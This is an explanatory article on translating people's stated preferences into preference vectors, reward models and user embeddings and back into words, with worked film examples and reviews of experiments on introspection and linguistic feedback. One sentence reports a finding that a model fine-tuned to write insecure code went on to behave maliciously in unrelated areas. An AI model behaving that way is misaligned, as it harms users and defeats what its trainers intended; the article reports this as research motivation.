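# Translating stated preferences into model representations and back into words

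## Preference vectors and the two directions of translation

People describe their tastes in sentences, such as "I love emotional films and am not into action". Recommender systems mostly hold the same sort of information as numbers, and so do the models that AI companies train on human judgements in order to steer their chatbots. A preference vector is a list of numbers that gives the value a person attaches to each feature of an option, whether the option is a film, a wine or a chatbot's answer. Encoding means turning a statement in words into a preference vector or some other internal representation. Decoding means the reverse, going from the numbers to a sentence. (Engineers also use "decoding" for the token-by-token production of text by a language model, which is a different matter.)

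No one can judge a translation into or out of preference vectors directly, the way a bilingual speaker can judge one between French and English. Any judgement has to rely on what people choose and what they recognise, which requires a little mathematics of choice.

### Utility, choice and fitting

A computer can evaluate a film only after the film has been turned into numbers. The feature map, written φ, takes an option and returns a vector. In the simplest case, somebody picks the features by hand and scores each film on them. More often now, φ is a frozen language encoder, a network trained earlier to turn text into vectors and left unchanged afterwards. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) wrote a short text card for each of 100 films, with title, genres, director, cast and a plot summary, and ran the cards through an encoder that returned 4,096 numbers for each.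 The individual numbers have no names, but a quality such as emotional depth, if the encoder captures it, corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted mix of the numbers. A preference dimension is a direction along which options differ and which people may value. A basis is a small set of preference dimensions that can be combined to express many people's preference vectors.

The preference vector, written θ, has one weight per feature. Linear utility multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

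utility = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … 

People are not perfectly consistent, so the next step gives a probability and not a verdict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

P(A over B) = σ(θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number per option determines them, only the difference between the two numbers matters, and it does not matter who is judging. The guide adds that real data often break these assumptions.

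A reward model, the component that scores a chatbot's candidate answers during training, commonly has the same form. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers often build one by adding a small linear head that turns a language model's final hidden state (its last internal vector) into a single score. The hidden state corresponds to φ and the head to θ. In the standard version, everyone shares one θ.

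Fitting applies the rule in reverse, inferring weights from choices. Each choice gives a difference vector δ, the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. Fitting looks for the θ that makes the observed choices most probable, which is the θ that maximizes the sum of log σ(θ·δ). Each choice moves θ along its own δ, and moves it further when the current θ gives that choice a lower probability. When there are few choices, some θ may predict all of them correctly. A longer θ in the same direction then fits even better, and the weights grow without limit, so practitioners add a penalty on the squared length of θ. With φ fixed, this procedure is ordinary logistic regression.

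### A film example, there and back

Suppose films are scored from 0 to 1 on action, emotional depth and humour, and the viewer loves emotional films and is not into action. The encoder has to choose a number for each phrase, say 1 for "love", 0.5 for "like", 0 for indifference or silence, −0.5 for "not into" and −1 for "prefer to skip". The viewer's preference vector is then θ = (−0.5, 1, 0), and two films compare as follows.

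| Feature | θ | Film A | Film B | θ × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Emotional depth | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Humour | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Utility difference | | | | 0.95 |

A difference of 0.95 gives a probability of 0.72 that the viewer picks film A.

The sentence did not fix the length of θ, though. If "love" had been worth 2 and "not into" −1, the same words would have given a utility difference of 1.90 and a probability of 0.87. This is harmless if the system only has to pick a film, because both vectors rank A above B. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model needs only to get the ranking right for the optimisation that follows. The arbitrary length becomes a problem when a system combines words with other evidence, because a longer vector then has more influence on the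 result. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the vector they built from people's verbal feedback was on a smaller scale than the one they fitted to the same people's choices, and they had to stretch it to the same length before using the two together.

Choices carry some information about the length of θ, since a viewer who picks A 87 times in 100 has a longer θ than one who picks it 72 times. But as Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, choice data of this kind reveal only the product of a person's tastes and a scale factor for how consistently the person chooses. A long θ may therefore belong to someone with strong tastes or to someone with mild tastes who chooses consistently.

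Applying the same conversion table in reverse turns θ = (−0.5, 1, 0) back into "You love emotional depth, aren't into action and are indifferent to humour". That is close to the original, but the viewer never mentioned humour. The zero meant only that no preference was given, and the decoded sentence presents it as stated indifference. If this viewer in fact loves humour as much as emotional depth, the true humour weight is 1, and the probability of choosing film A over film B drops from 0.72 to 0.61.

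Rounding also loses information, because a limited set of phrases has to cover a continuous range of weights. Action weights of −0.5 and −0.3 both come out as "aren't into", yet they can rank two films differently, so someone who has only the sentence can't always tell which film the viewer would prefer. Let film C have action 0.9 and emotional depth 0.8, and film D 0.1 and 0.5, with no humour in either. At −0.5 the utilities are 0.35 for C and 0.45 for D, so the viewer slightly prefers D. At −0.3 they are 0.53 and 0.47, so the viewer leans towards C.

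A linear θ over individual features cannot represent some stated preferences. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) describe a film lover who generally avoids violence unless the cinematography is great, and who wants science fiction especially at the end of the week. Linear utility adds up separate contributions, so a negative weight on violence lowers a film's score by the same amount whether or not the cinematography is great. To represent the exception, somebody has to add a feature for violence combined with great cinematography, and then another for science fiction at the end of the week.

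### Four places where a system can keep a preference

The film example stored the preference as weights on named features, which is the easiest arrangement to read. Radlinski and colleagues describe an early recommender by Balog and colleagues that represented each user as weights on pairs of tags and put the weights into words with templates such as "You don't like [tag1] unless [tag2]". Decoding takes little work when every number already has a label, but the weights can't represent a taste outside the list of features. In Balog and colleagues' system, users could also edit the sentences only by deleting parts of them.

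A system can also leave the preference as text. A textual profile is a short description of what a person likes, written by the person or by a model, and the system places it in a language model's prompt whenever it needs a prediction. Radlinski and colleagues proposed that recommenders rely on such profiles alone, and divided the work into writing a profile from ratings or past behaviour and recommending from the finished profile. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) presents a working version for film and travel reviews, as a replacement for "uninterpretable user embeddings". Translation still seems to happen inside the network, which has to turn the words into internal numbers and the numbers into a score for every prediction. The user sees only the profile and the recommendation.

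The user embeddings that the 2024 paper proposed replacing are vectors learned from people's behaviour, each representing one person in a recommender or reward model. The arithmetic can be the same as in the film example. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) give each user a short vector of weights, multiply it by the scores of a set of base functions just as θ multiplies φ, and apply the Bradley–Terry model to the result. Once the base functions have been learned, 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate a new user's weights. But a neural network learned the base functions from many people's choices, and none of them has a name. There is also no single correct set, since one can mix the base functions together and adjust the users' weights to match without changing any prediction.

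The least visible place for a preference is a direction in a network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network processes an input. Engineers have to find a preference there rather than write it in. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) studied a recommender that reads textual profiles, and obtained a "crime" direction by subtracting its average activations for romance from its average activations for crime. Such a direction is called a steering vector when a multiple of it is added to the activations to try to shift the output. Their recommender also shows that a preference can be in more than one of the four places at once, since it had a preference in both its input text and its activations.

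### What a good translation must do

Radlinski and colleagues say that a textual profile must lead to useful recommendations and let the user correct the system by editing it. Ideally, it is also a description the user would have written or would agree with. These three demands also make sense as tests of any translation between words and preference vectors, in either direction.

Prediction is the most familiar of these. The experimenter sets aside some of a person's choices, obtains θ from the rest or from the person's words, and uses it to predict the choices set aside. The share predicted correctly is the held-out accuracy. With two options per choice, random guessing would score about 50%.

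When someone edits a stated preference, the model's behaviour must also change to match. Mamie and van den Bergh found a clear case where it did not. They rewrote a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers and had the recommender score 330 films, 110 each of romance, action and crime. The internal representation changed and predicted ratings rose, but by about as much for romance as for crime, and the share of crime films in the top 50 went only from 28% to 30%. To find out which step had failed, they then bypassed the words and injected the crime direction directly. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, swung from a 6% to a 100% probability that the user preferred crime, while the average rank of crime films shifted by at most 0.2 places out of 330. As they acknowledge, the probe's swing is partly built in because the injected direction is the one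 the probe reads, so the main finding is that the ranking barely moved.

They blame the training objective rather than text profiles as such, and the evidence supports them. The recommender had learned to predict ratings of films that users had already chosen to review. When given titles and descriptions, it did no better than chance at picking out a film the user had liked from among 99 the user had never interacted with, whereas an older method trained to rank films did well on the same task. The model had captured hardly any personal taste for an edited sentence to change. A null result on this test can therefore mean either that the translation was bad or that the recommender did not respond to preferences at all, and an experimenter needs a check like theirs to tell which.

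The remaining test is whether the person reads the decoded sentence and judges it to be right. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's editable list of interests on Instagram and Facebook. It reports 7,261 ratings from 393 users, who judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. *CLEAR* calls an interest layer "legible" if people can assess its entries, and separately requires edits to be "consequential", meaning that they change what the recommender delivers.

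A user embedding may predict choices very well yet contain nothing the user would recognise. Conversely, in one condition of the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants preferred the taste profiles that took account of their verbal feedback, although the feedback had not made the model any better at predicting their choices. People can like a description of themselves that isn't informative, so a study that reports only approval has not shown that the numbers behind the description are right.

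### The claim that the methods are underdeveloped

Language models easily parse sentences about films, so Wojtowicz and colleagues find it ironic that methods for translating such sentences into latent preference representations, and back, "remain underdeveloped". They say this in one sentence of their introduction, and the paper contains no survey to support it. They know the field, but they also have a stake in the claim because their paper offers a new method.

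Guo and colleagues, by contrast, report that parts of CLEAR have run in production for more than a year. Their system encodes a typed interest as a vector that queries the recommender's index of items, at a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. However, they describe the list of interests as a layer inside the recommender and say they have not made its entire latent state visible. A company can thus accept and display words while the underlying vectors, which hold whatever else the recommender has learned about a person, remain mostly untranslated. The verdict on the claim may well differ between encoding and decoding, and among the places where a system keeps preferences.

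Translating preferences into words would let users correct a recommender's inferences. A recommender may keep serving a topic long after a passing interest has ended, and a user who could read the inference could delete it. Radlinski and colleagues add that people sometimes want recommendations for things they have not watched before, which a record of their behaviour cannot show. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the concern to the training of language models. They cite Betley and colleagues' finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to behave maliciously in areas far from coding, which no human teacher would have expected it to learn from that training. If the inference had appeared in words during training, someone could have contested it.

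Verbal feedback can also reduce the number of choices a system needs. In the film experiment, each participant made only 20 choices, while the encoder represented each film with 4,096 numbers. Verbal feedback helped the model most when it had seen only a few of those choices. Suppose a system with just three features starts at θ = (0, 0, 0) and sees the viewer choose film A over film B. The films differ by (−0.7, 0.6, −0.5), and a first fitting step of size 1 moves θ half that distance, to (−0.35, 0.3, −0.25). This step attributes the choice to every difference between the films, so the viewer now appears to dislike humour. A brief comment from the viewer could have corrected that impression, which the choice alone cannot do.

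## What words and choices can determine in theory

### One choice, many explanations

In the film example, a single choice made a viewer look averse to humour, and a better method of fitting the weights would not have prevented this. Suppose film A scores one point higher than film B on both emotional depth and humour, so that δ = (1, 1), and a viewer picks A. A viewer who cares only about emotional depth has θ = (1, 0), and one who cares only about humour has θ = (0, 1). In both cases the utility difference θ·δ is 1 and the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.73 of picking A, so the choice is equally good evidence for both vectors. It is equally good evidence for any other two weights that add up to 1, including (3, −2), which describes someone who loves emotional depth and hates humour.

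This is called underdetermination, meaning that many preference vectors fit the same data equally well. A penalty on squared length picks one of them by favouring short vectors, which here means dividing the credit equally. To tell the two viewers apart, the system needs another choice, ideally between a film with more emotional depth and one with more humour.

Each choice tests only one direction. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that for language models, in the linear case, comparisons can identify only the directions spanned by the differences between the embeddings of the compared responses. The 20 choices that each participant made in the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues could span at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions. Along the remaining 4,076 or more, θ could change by any amount without changing the probability of any observed choice. *ResponseRank*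 (2025) adds that utilities are comparable only between items or features that the training comparisons connect, so votes between poems, however many, can't determine how a poem ranks against a recipe.

People get around this with background knowledge. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State, presumably for its small classes and not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't include such knowledge, so if alphabetical position is one of the features, that feature explains the choice as well as class size does.

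A sentence can supply what is missing. Say the viewer who picked film A adds "because of the first", meaning emotional depth. One way to use the remark is as a prior, a guess θ̄ about the preference vector that the fit departs from only as far as the choices demand. The fitted θ is then the one that minimizes

−log σ(θ·δ) + ½‖θ − θ̄‖²

With no remark, θ̄ = (0, 0) and the fitted vector is (0.34, 0.34). With the remark encoded as θ̄ = (1, 0), the fitted vector is (1.20, 0.20). The viewer then chooses between two films, one of which has one point more emotional depth and one point less humour than the other. The first vector gives a probability of 0.5 that the viewer takes the more emotional film, and the second gives 0.73.

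The choice raised both weights by 0.20 over the prior, so the gap between them comes entirely from the sentence. Further choices with δ = (1, 1) will never reveal whether the viewer was wrong about the reason, so words have the most influence where choices cannot check them.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, treat the reason for a choice as a second observation rather than a prior. Their system shows a person two trajectories of a simulated car, asks which is better, and then asks which feature was most responsible. They assume that people name feature f with probability proportional to exp(β·θ_f·|δ_f|), where β measures how reliably people identify their own reasons. At β = 2.5, a value used in the simulations, a viewer with θ = (1, 0) would name the first feature 92% of the time and a viewer with θ = (0, 1) would name it 8% of the time. Naming the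 first feature therefore makes the first vector 12 times as likely as the second, whereas the choice alone left them equally likely.

Ten students then trained the car with and without giving reasons, answering 20 questions of each kind. In new traffic situations, they preferred the trajectory from the training with reasons 74% of the time. Some of that gain may come from the pairs of trajectories they were shown. The system that asked for reasons also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and people in a pilot study compared such pairs far more consistently.

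### Why a single learned column has no fixed meaning

Basu and colleagues could ask about speed or distance to other cars because their features had names. Many personalised reward models instead learn their features from users' choices. Such a model stores a basis V (a matrix whose columns are learned directions) and a short list of weights w for each user. The user's preference vector is θ = Vw. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and each user's w with R⁻¹w leaves θ unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. The model's predictions therefore stay the same for every user.

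The film viewer with weights of −0.5 on action and 1 on emotional depth shows what this does to a description. Leave humour out, and let R turn the basis by 45 degrees:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Weights w | θ = Vw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original basis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Rotated basis | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.35, 1.06) | (−0.5, 1) |

The weight on column 1 has changed from negative to positive, and the column now represents a mixture of action and emotional depth instead of action alone. Training on choices does not favor either version. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a column's similarity to a named concept is meaningless in its model, because a suitable R can give that similarity any value without changing a prediction.

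With a single column, the only change that preserves its length is a sign flip. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model in which several experts share one reward function and each has a trust weight. The probabilities depend only on the products of reward and trust, so reversing the signs of both leaves every probability unchanged. The flipped version ranks the best option worst and treats the reliable experts as always choosing wrongly, but it fits the data equally well. In this model, the reward's starting values determine which version training reaches.

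The product Vw is unchanged by all of this, so a decoder should describe the user's whole direction, not the individual weights. Eldagla and colleagues report only such directions. When they want separate axes, they compute them from differences between users. This ties the axes to the predictions, but people may not have words for them. A designer can also fix the columns of V before fitting anyone's weights, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do with dimensions that already have names. V then cannot rotate, and a weight on "emotional depth" keeps its meaning. Neither method recovers the parts of θ that the choices never tested.

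### What a sentence rules out

The statement "I prefer emotional films to action films" rules out only half of all possible preference vectors. If we score a purely emotional film as (0, 1) and a pure action film as (1, 0), the statement is true whenever the weight on emotional depth exceeds the weight on action. The vectors that meet this condition lie on one side of a line, or of a flat boundary called a hyperplane when there are more than two features. They include our viewer's (−0.5, 1), but also (0.9, 1), for someone who likes action nearly as much as emotional depth, and (−3, −2), for someone who dislikes both.

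Further sentences narrow the region but never reduce it to a single point. Two viewers may give the same description of themselves, that they like emotional depth and humour, when one has weights θ = (1, 0.1) on those qualities and the other has θ = (0.1, 1). They would disagree about almost every pair of films in which one has more emotional depth and the other has more humour.

Even the half-space depends on how the statement is interpreted. In *Unstructuring User Preferences*, Domshlak and Joachims (2012) note that "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" might mean every compact car over every SUV, or compact cars only when all else is equal, and they doubt that an agreed reading is possible. Their method keeps assumptions to a minimum by constraining only the attributes that the statement mentions. A statement containing "or" then produces several constraints. If being powerful or fast matters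 more than having had no accident, three inequalities must hold: one for cars that are both powerful and fast, one for powerful cars that aren't fast, and one for fast cars that aren't powerful.

The vector chosen from the region is the shortest one that satisfies every constraint by a margin of 1. For the sentence about emotional and action films, this rule gives (−0.5, 0.5). The −0.5 represents a dislike of action films that the viewer never expressed and that comes from the rule.

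Intensity words narrow the region less than one might hope, because people don't agree on how strong a liking "love" expresses. Choices can't provide a zero point either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each response an average reward and a spread, and proves that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the two. For example, adding the same constant to every average changes no preference probability. The remedy is to also ask whether a response clears each of two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its average must be 1 and its spread 1. "Love" would fix a scale in the same way if everyone applied it by the same standard, such as being willing to watch the film again, but in ordinary use they don't.

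Representing "not" requires weights that can be negative, and the word can mean either dislike or indifference. The formula that Basu and colleagues use for reasons multiplies a signed weight by the absolute size of a difference, so a feature that someone strongly dislikes comes out as the least likely reason for a choice, even when the person made that choice to avoid the feature.

"Unless" is harder because it needs a term for a combination of attributes. For example, Radlinski and colleagues' film lover accepts violence only when the cinematography is great. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* compares two older formalisms for such cases. Conditional preference networks store rules of the form "if this, then I prefer that". They are quick to elicit, but simple ones cannot represent most complete rankings. Generalised additive decompositions add up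 utilities over small overlapping groups of attributes and can represent more rankings.

### Weights that cannot go negative

Some models are built in a way that prevents them from representing dislike. LoRe, a method for learning individual users' reward weights, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so they can be read as percentages. If the basis has only one column, every user's weight on it is 1, and people who love action get the same reward function as people who hate it. With several columns, each user's reward function is based on a weighted average of the columns. If every column points at least slightly towards action, every such average does too, and the model cannot represent a user who dislikes action.

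Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial users who all judged the same responses. The users disagreed on 37% of the distinct response pairs. With one column, LoRe's held-out accuracy was 0.51, which is chance, while Eldagla and colleagues' model with signed weights reached 0.89. The two methods differ in other ways, but LoRe also reached 0.89 with two columns, so the sign constraint seems to explain the gap. Two columns can point in opposite directions, v and −v. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then give 0.6v, a liking, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give −0.4v, a dislike.

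The repair needs few columns, since three spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to reach every direction in a plane. But it makes the weights harder to interpret, because a dislike of action may then appear as a mixture of two columns, neither of which is about action.

### Making any ranking additive

If "unless" needs a term for a combination, one could supply a term for every combination in advance. Domshlak and Joachims did this in a paper first presented in 2005. They describe each option by n yes-or-no attributes and create a feature for every set of attribute values. With two attributes, "violent" and "beautifully shot", there are eight useful features: each attribute present, each absent, and the four pairings. They proved that any ranking of the options is then a weighted sum of features, because every complete description has its own feature, whose weight can be the option's place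 in the ranking.

The drawback is the number of features. For n attributes there are formally 4ⁿ, of which 3ⁿ − 1 are useful. Ten attributes distinguish 1,024 options but generate 59,048 useful features, so there are far more weights than options to rank. Each feature has a readable name, which was part of the aim. The computer scientist Jon Doyle had asked whether one could find dimensions that make utility linear and "also mean something to human interpreters", and an earlier result by Yoav Shoham had guaranteed only the linearity. But nobody could read 59,048 weights, and they are far more underdetermined than ten weights would be.

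Domshlak and Joachims avoid the heavy computation by using a kernel, a function that computes the similarity of two options in the large space without listing the features. Fitting 64 general statements took under a tenth of a second. To choose among the many vectors that fit, they favour short vectors and small combinations. They tested the method on film ratings from 45 people, using a decision-tree program to extract statements such as "prefers thrillers from the 80s over non-classic horror movies". The resulting utilities put about 27% of film pairs in the wrong order. Allowing larger combinations helped when there were many statements, so interactions mattered for these viewers. The viewers did not write the statements themselves, so the test leaves out most of the difficulty of interpreting real sentences.

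Modern encoders similarly make linearity a weak restriction. The 100 films in the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues each have 4,096 coordinates. Unless the films' vectors are linearly dependent, every ranking of the 100, even an alphabetical one, has some θ that reproduces it. Linearity becomes a significant restriction only after the system reduces those coordinates to ten named dimensions, which may not be able to represent a taste that depends on a combination of qualities.

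The theorem covers rankings, but real comparisons don't always form a ranking. A single score per option can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, and found more circularity than sampling noise would produce. A single score per model can't represent this excess circularity, however many features go into the score.

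### When choices are a poor record of preference

Even if all these gaps were closed, with unlimited choices in every direction and every interaction term included, the fitted vector would predict what people choose, which may differ from what they prefer. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give that name to any task whose real target is a mental state that the behavioural data don't record. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos, can't resist them, and used to buy only small bags. Because the Doritos keep getting eaten, the pantry orders ever larger bags. More data would improve its predictions of what the owner eats without helping it serve the owner any better.

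Kleinberg and colleagues' evidence from real systems includes an audit of Facebook. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for interest in the content, although users said they valued those posts equally. People may be reluctant to admit such a bias, but two other results support the interpretation that the feed had learned from automatic clicks. Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version.

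Xing models part of the problem by writing the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value on full reflection, β is the attention the person pays to that difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. A large difference that people barely notice can produce the same choices as a small one that they notice easily, so choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

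Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Let A be worth 2, B 1 and C 0, and suppose that B is obviously better than C while A's advantages over both are subtle. In 1,000 votes on each pair, A might beat B and C 525 times each, and B might beat C 622 times. The majority is right on every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, because with equal numbers of votes per pair it ranks options by total wins, and B has 1,097 to A's 1,050. The circular votes in Chatbot Arena are consistent with this mechanism but don't establish it, because pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce cycles.

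A comment could help here, since "I couldn't tell" and "they're equally good" mean different things but produce the same split vote. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn how clicks relate to considered preferences, then applying that relation to everyone. They don't expect a perfect correction. Search engines improved once their designers allowed for people's habit of clicking on results near the top, even though the designers knew nothing else about the searcher's state of mind.

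By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can measure true preferences. So it matters whether a system asks people what they actually want or what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on each. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually want, and enjoyed them more. But they felt that recommendations based on what they would ideally want made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for them.

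## Human experiments on stating preferences and teaching them in words

### How well people know their own weights

Words can tell us what choices don't reveal only if people know what they value, and psychologists have long doubted that they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

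Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein compared stated weights with fitted ones in a 1971 review of research on judgment. In the studies they reviewed, researchers fitted weights to a judge's ratings by regression and also asked the judge how much each cue had mattered. Three cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the variance that the regression could predict, but judges overstated the importance of minor cues and understated that of the few main ones. An encoder that used these stated weights without correction would spread the weight too evenly across cues.

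Asking for reasons can also change the preference. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from 1st to 44th. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The drop suggests that giving reasons changed the ratings, although expert opinion is a questionable standard for taste.

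A much larger test in 2025 was more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had put on each attribute. The options were hypothetical homes to rent in two studies and real films in a third, and each study recruited 300 people. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such participants the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. *Faithfulness*, the measure used for language models, is the same correlation, and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that report on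 their own decisions.

Participants' own reports also matched the fitted weights better than observers' estimates did, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Decision scientists also underestimated the participants. When 147 of them predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

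Part of the disagreement with older research may come from how researchers fitted the weights. Morris and colleagues say that studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone adds up weighted attributes, as linear utility does. Only 40% of their participants did, while the rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. A model that ignores these shortcuts can make an accurate report look wrong. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

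The stockings result is still compatible with the new one, because the shoppers did not value position. In Xing's model of choice, position would belong to the default η, the part of the log-odds that comes from habit. People may report the weights in θ quite well but miss such defaults entirely.

The conditions in these studies were also unusually favourable. The researchers named the attributes, told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked for the weights right after the 100 choices. Someone describing their taste in films to a recommender has none of this help. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including people's own sense of how much insight they have, reliably predicted it. A system would have to check a person's statements against some of their choices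 to learn how far to trust them.

The studies measured the accuracy of people's reported weights against weights fitted to their choices, so they can't show that people know anything the choices don't reveal. They do suggest that a short report could replace many choices. By one of the paper's measures, the reported weights carried 72% to 81% of the information in the fitted ones.

### From a comment to reward weights

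People rarely volunteer a list of weights, though. They say "good job" or "not that one", and a learner has to work out which features the remark is about. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied such remarks in a two-player game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing the values. The teacher, who could see them, then typed whatever feedback seemed useful. The researchers recruited 104 pairs online, and each pair played ten levels. The teachers wrote in their own words, but the experimenters had assigned the values and so knew the true weights.

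There are nine kinds of object, three colours by three shapes, and the learner has to find one weight for each. Sumers and colleagues' method begins by classifying each message by form, because the form determines which features the message is about. *Evaluative* feedback concerns what the robot has just collected. *Imperative* feedback concerns what it should have collected, such as the objects in another corner, and *descriptive* feedback names the features outright. An off-the-shelf sentiment tool then gives the message a score, which they multiply by 30. Some of their examples:

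| Message | Form | Features it is about | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Objects just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | Objects in that corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Descriptive | Blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow objects | −16 |

The last step is a regression. Let f be the vector of target features, scaled so that its entries sum to 1, and w the teacher's weights. The model assumes that the sentiment equals f·w plus noise, and updates its estimate of w after each message. Every weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The message about light-blue squares therefore moves the weight on blue squares from 0 to 13 × 25/25.5, about 12.7, and does not change the other weights.

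Praise is less informative. Suppose the robot has just collected two pink squares and two blue circles when the teacher types "Keep it up excellent". The entries of f are 0.5 for each kind, and both weights rise to about 16.3. If pink squares are worth 9 points each and blue circles −1, the teacher still has reason to be pleased, but the learner now wrongly values the circles. This is the same equal division of credit that a single choice produced in the film example. But evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, and descriptive feedback in only 34%. Teachers tended to describe features early on and switch to praise as the learner improved.

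Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The "literal" learner applies the method unchanged. The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions about conversation. If a message has no detectable sentiment, like "pink circles", the learner treats it as a recommendation and scores it +15. After each message, it also slightly lowers the weights of all the features the teacher did not mention, on the assumption that a helpful teacher would have mentioned anything worth collecting. The encoder in the film example instead treated unmentioned features as ones the person was indifferent to.

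The third learner is a small neural network that maps a message directly to nine weights. It averages the learned vectors of the words, appends a count of what the robot collected, and passes both through one hidden layer. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 episodes from the human pairs, plus copies in which they swapped the colours and shapes. Unlike the other two learners, it needed no hand-written rules to recognise "magenta" as pink.

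In the live evaluation, 148 new participants each taught one of the three learners. Each learner's score is the percentage of the highest possible points it earned, averaged over the ten levels. The pragmatic learner scored 42.8%, the network 35.0% and the literal learner 34.7%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%. The pragmatic learner was reliably better than the other two, and the difference between those two could easily be due to chance.

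Describing this result as "near-human" requires some care. Unlike the models, the human learners had also seen their running score, which revealed something about the values. On the other hand, the human average includes pairs in which the learner ignored the messages or the teacher misunderstood the game.

The pragmatic learner's two assumptions helped most with descriptive feedback. When Sumers and colleagues gave the learners only descriptive messages from the earlier games and tested them on 100 new levels, the literal learner scored 40.6%, the network 53.2% and the pragmatic learner 58.2%. The network had learned from examples much of what was built into the pragmatic learner, but it mishandled descriptive messages with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data. An encoder with the same flaw would misread sentences in which people say what they dislike.

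### Why the speaker chose those words

The pragmatic learner's assumptions are rules of thumb. A more principled approach is to model how a speaker chooses words and infer the speaker's preferences from them. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) does this for someone booking flights. In its example, a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The choice of flight alone could reflect a preference for JetBlue or for expensive flights. But the customer named the airline when they could have said "the expensive one", which suggests that they like JetBlue.

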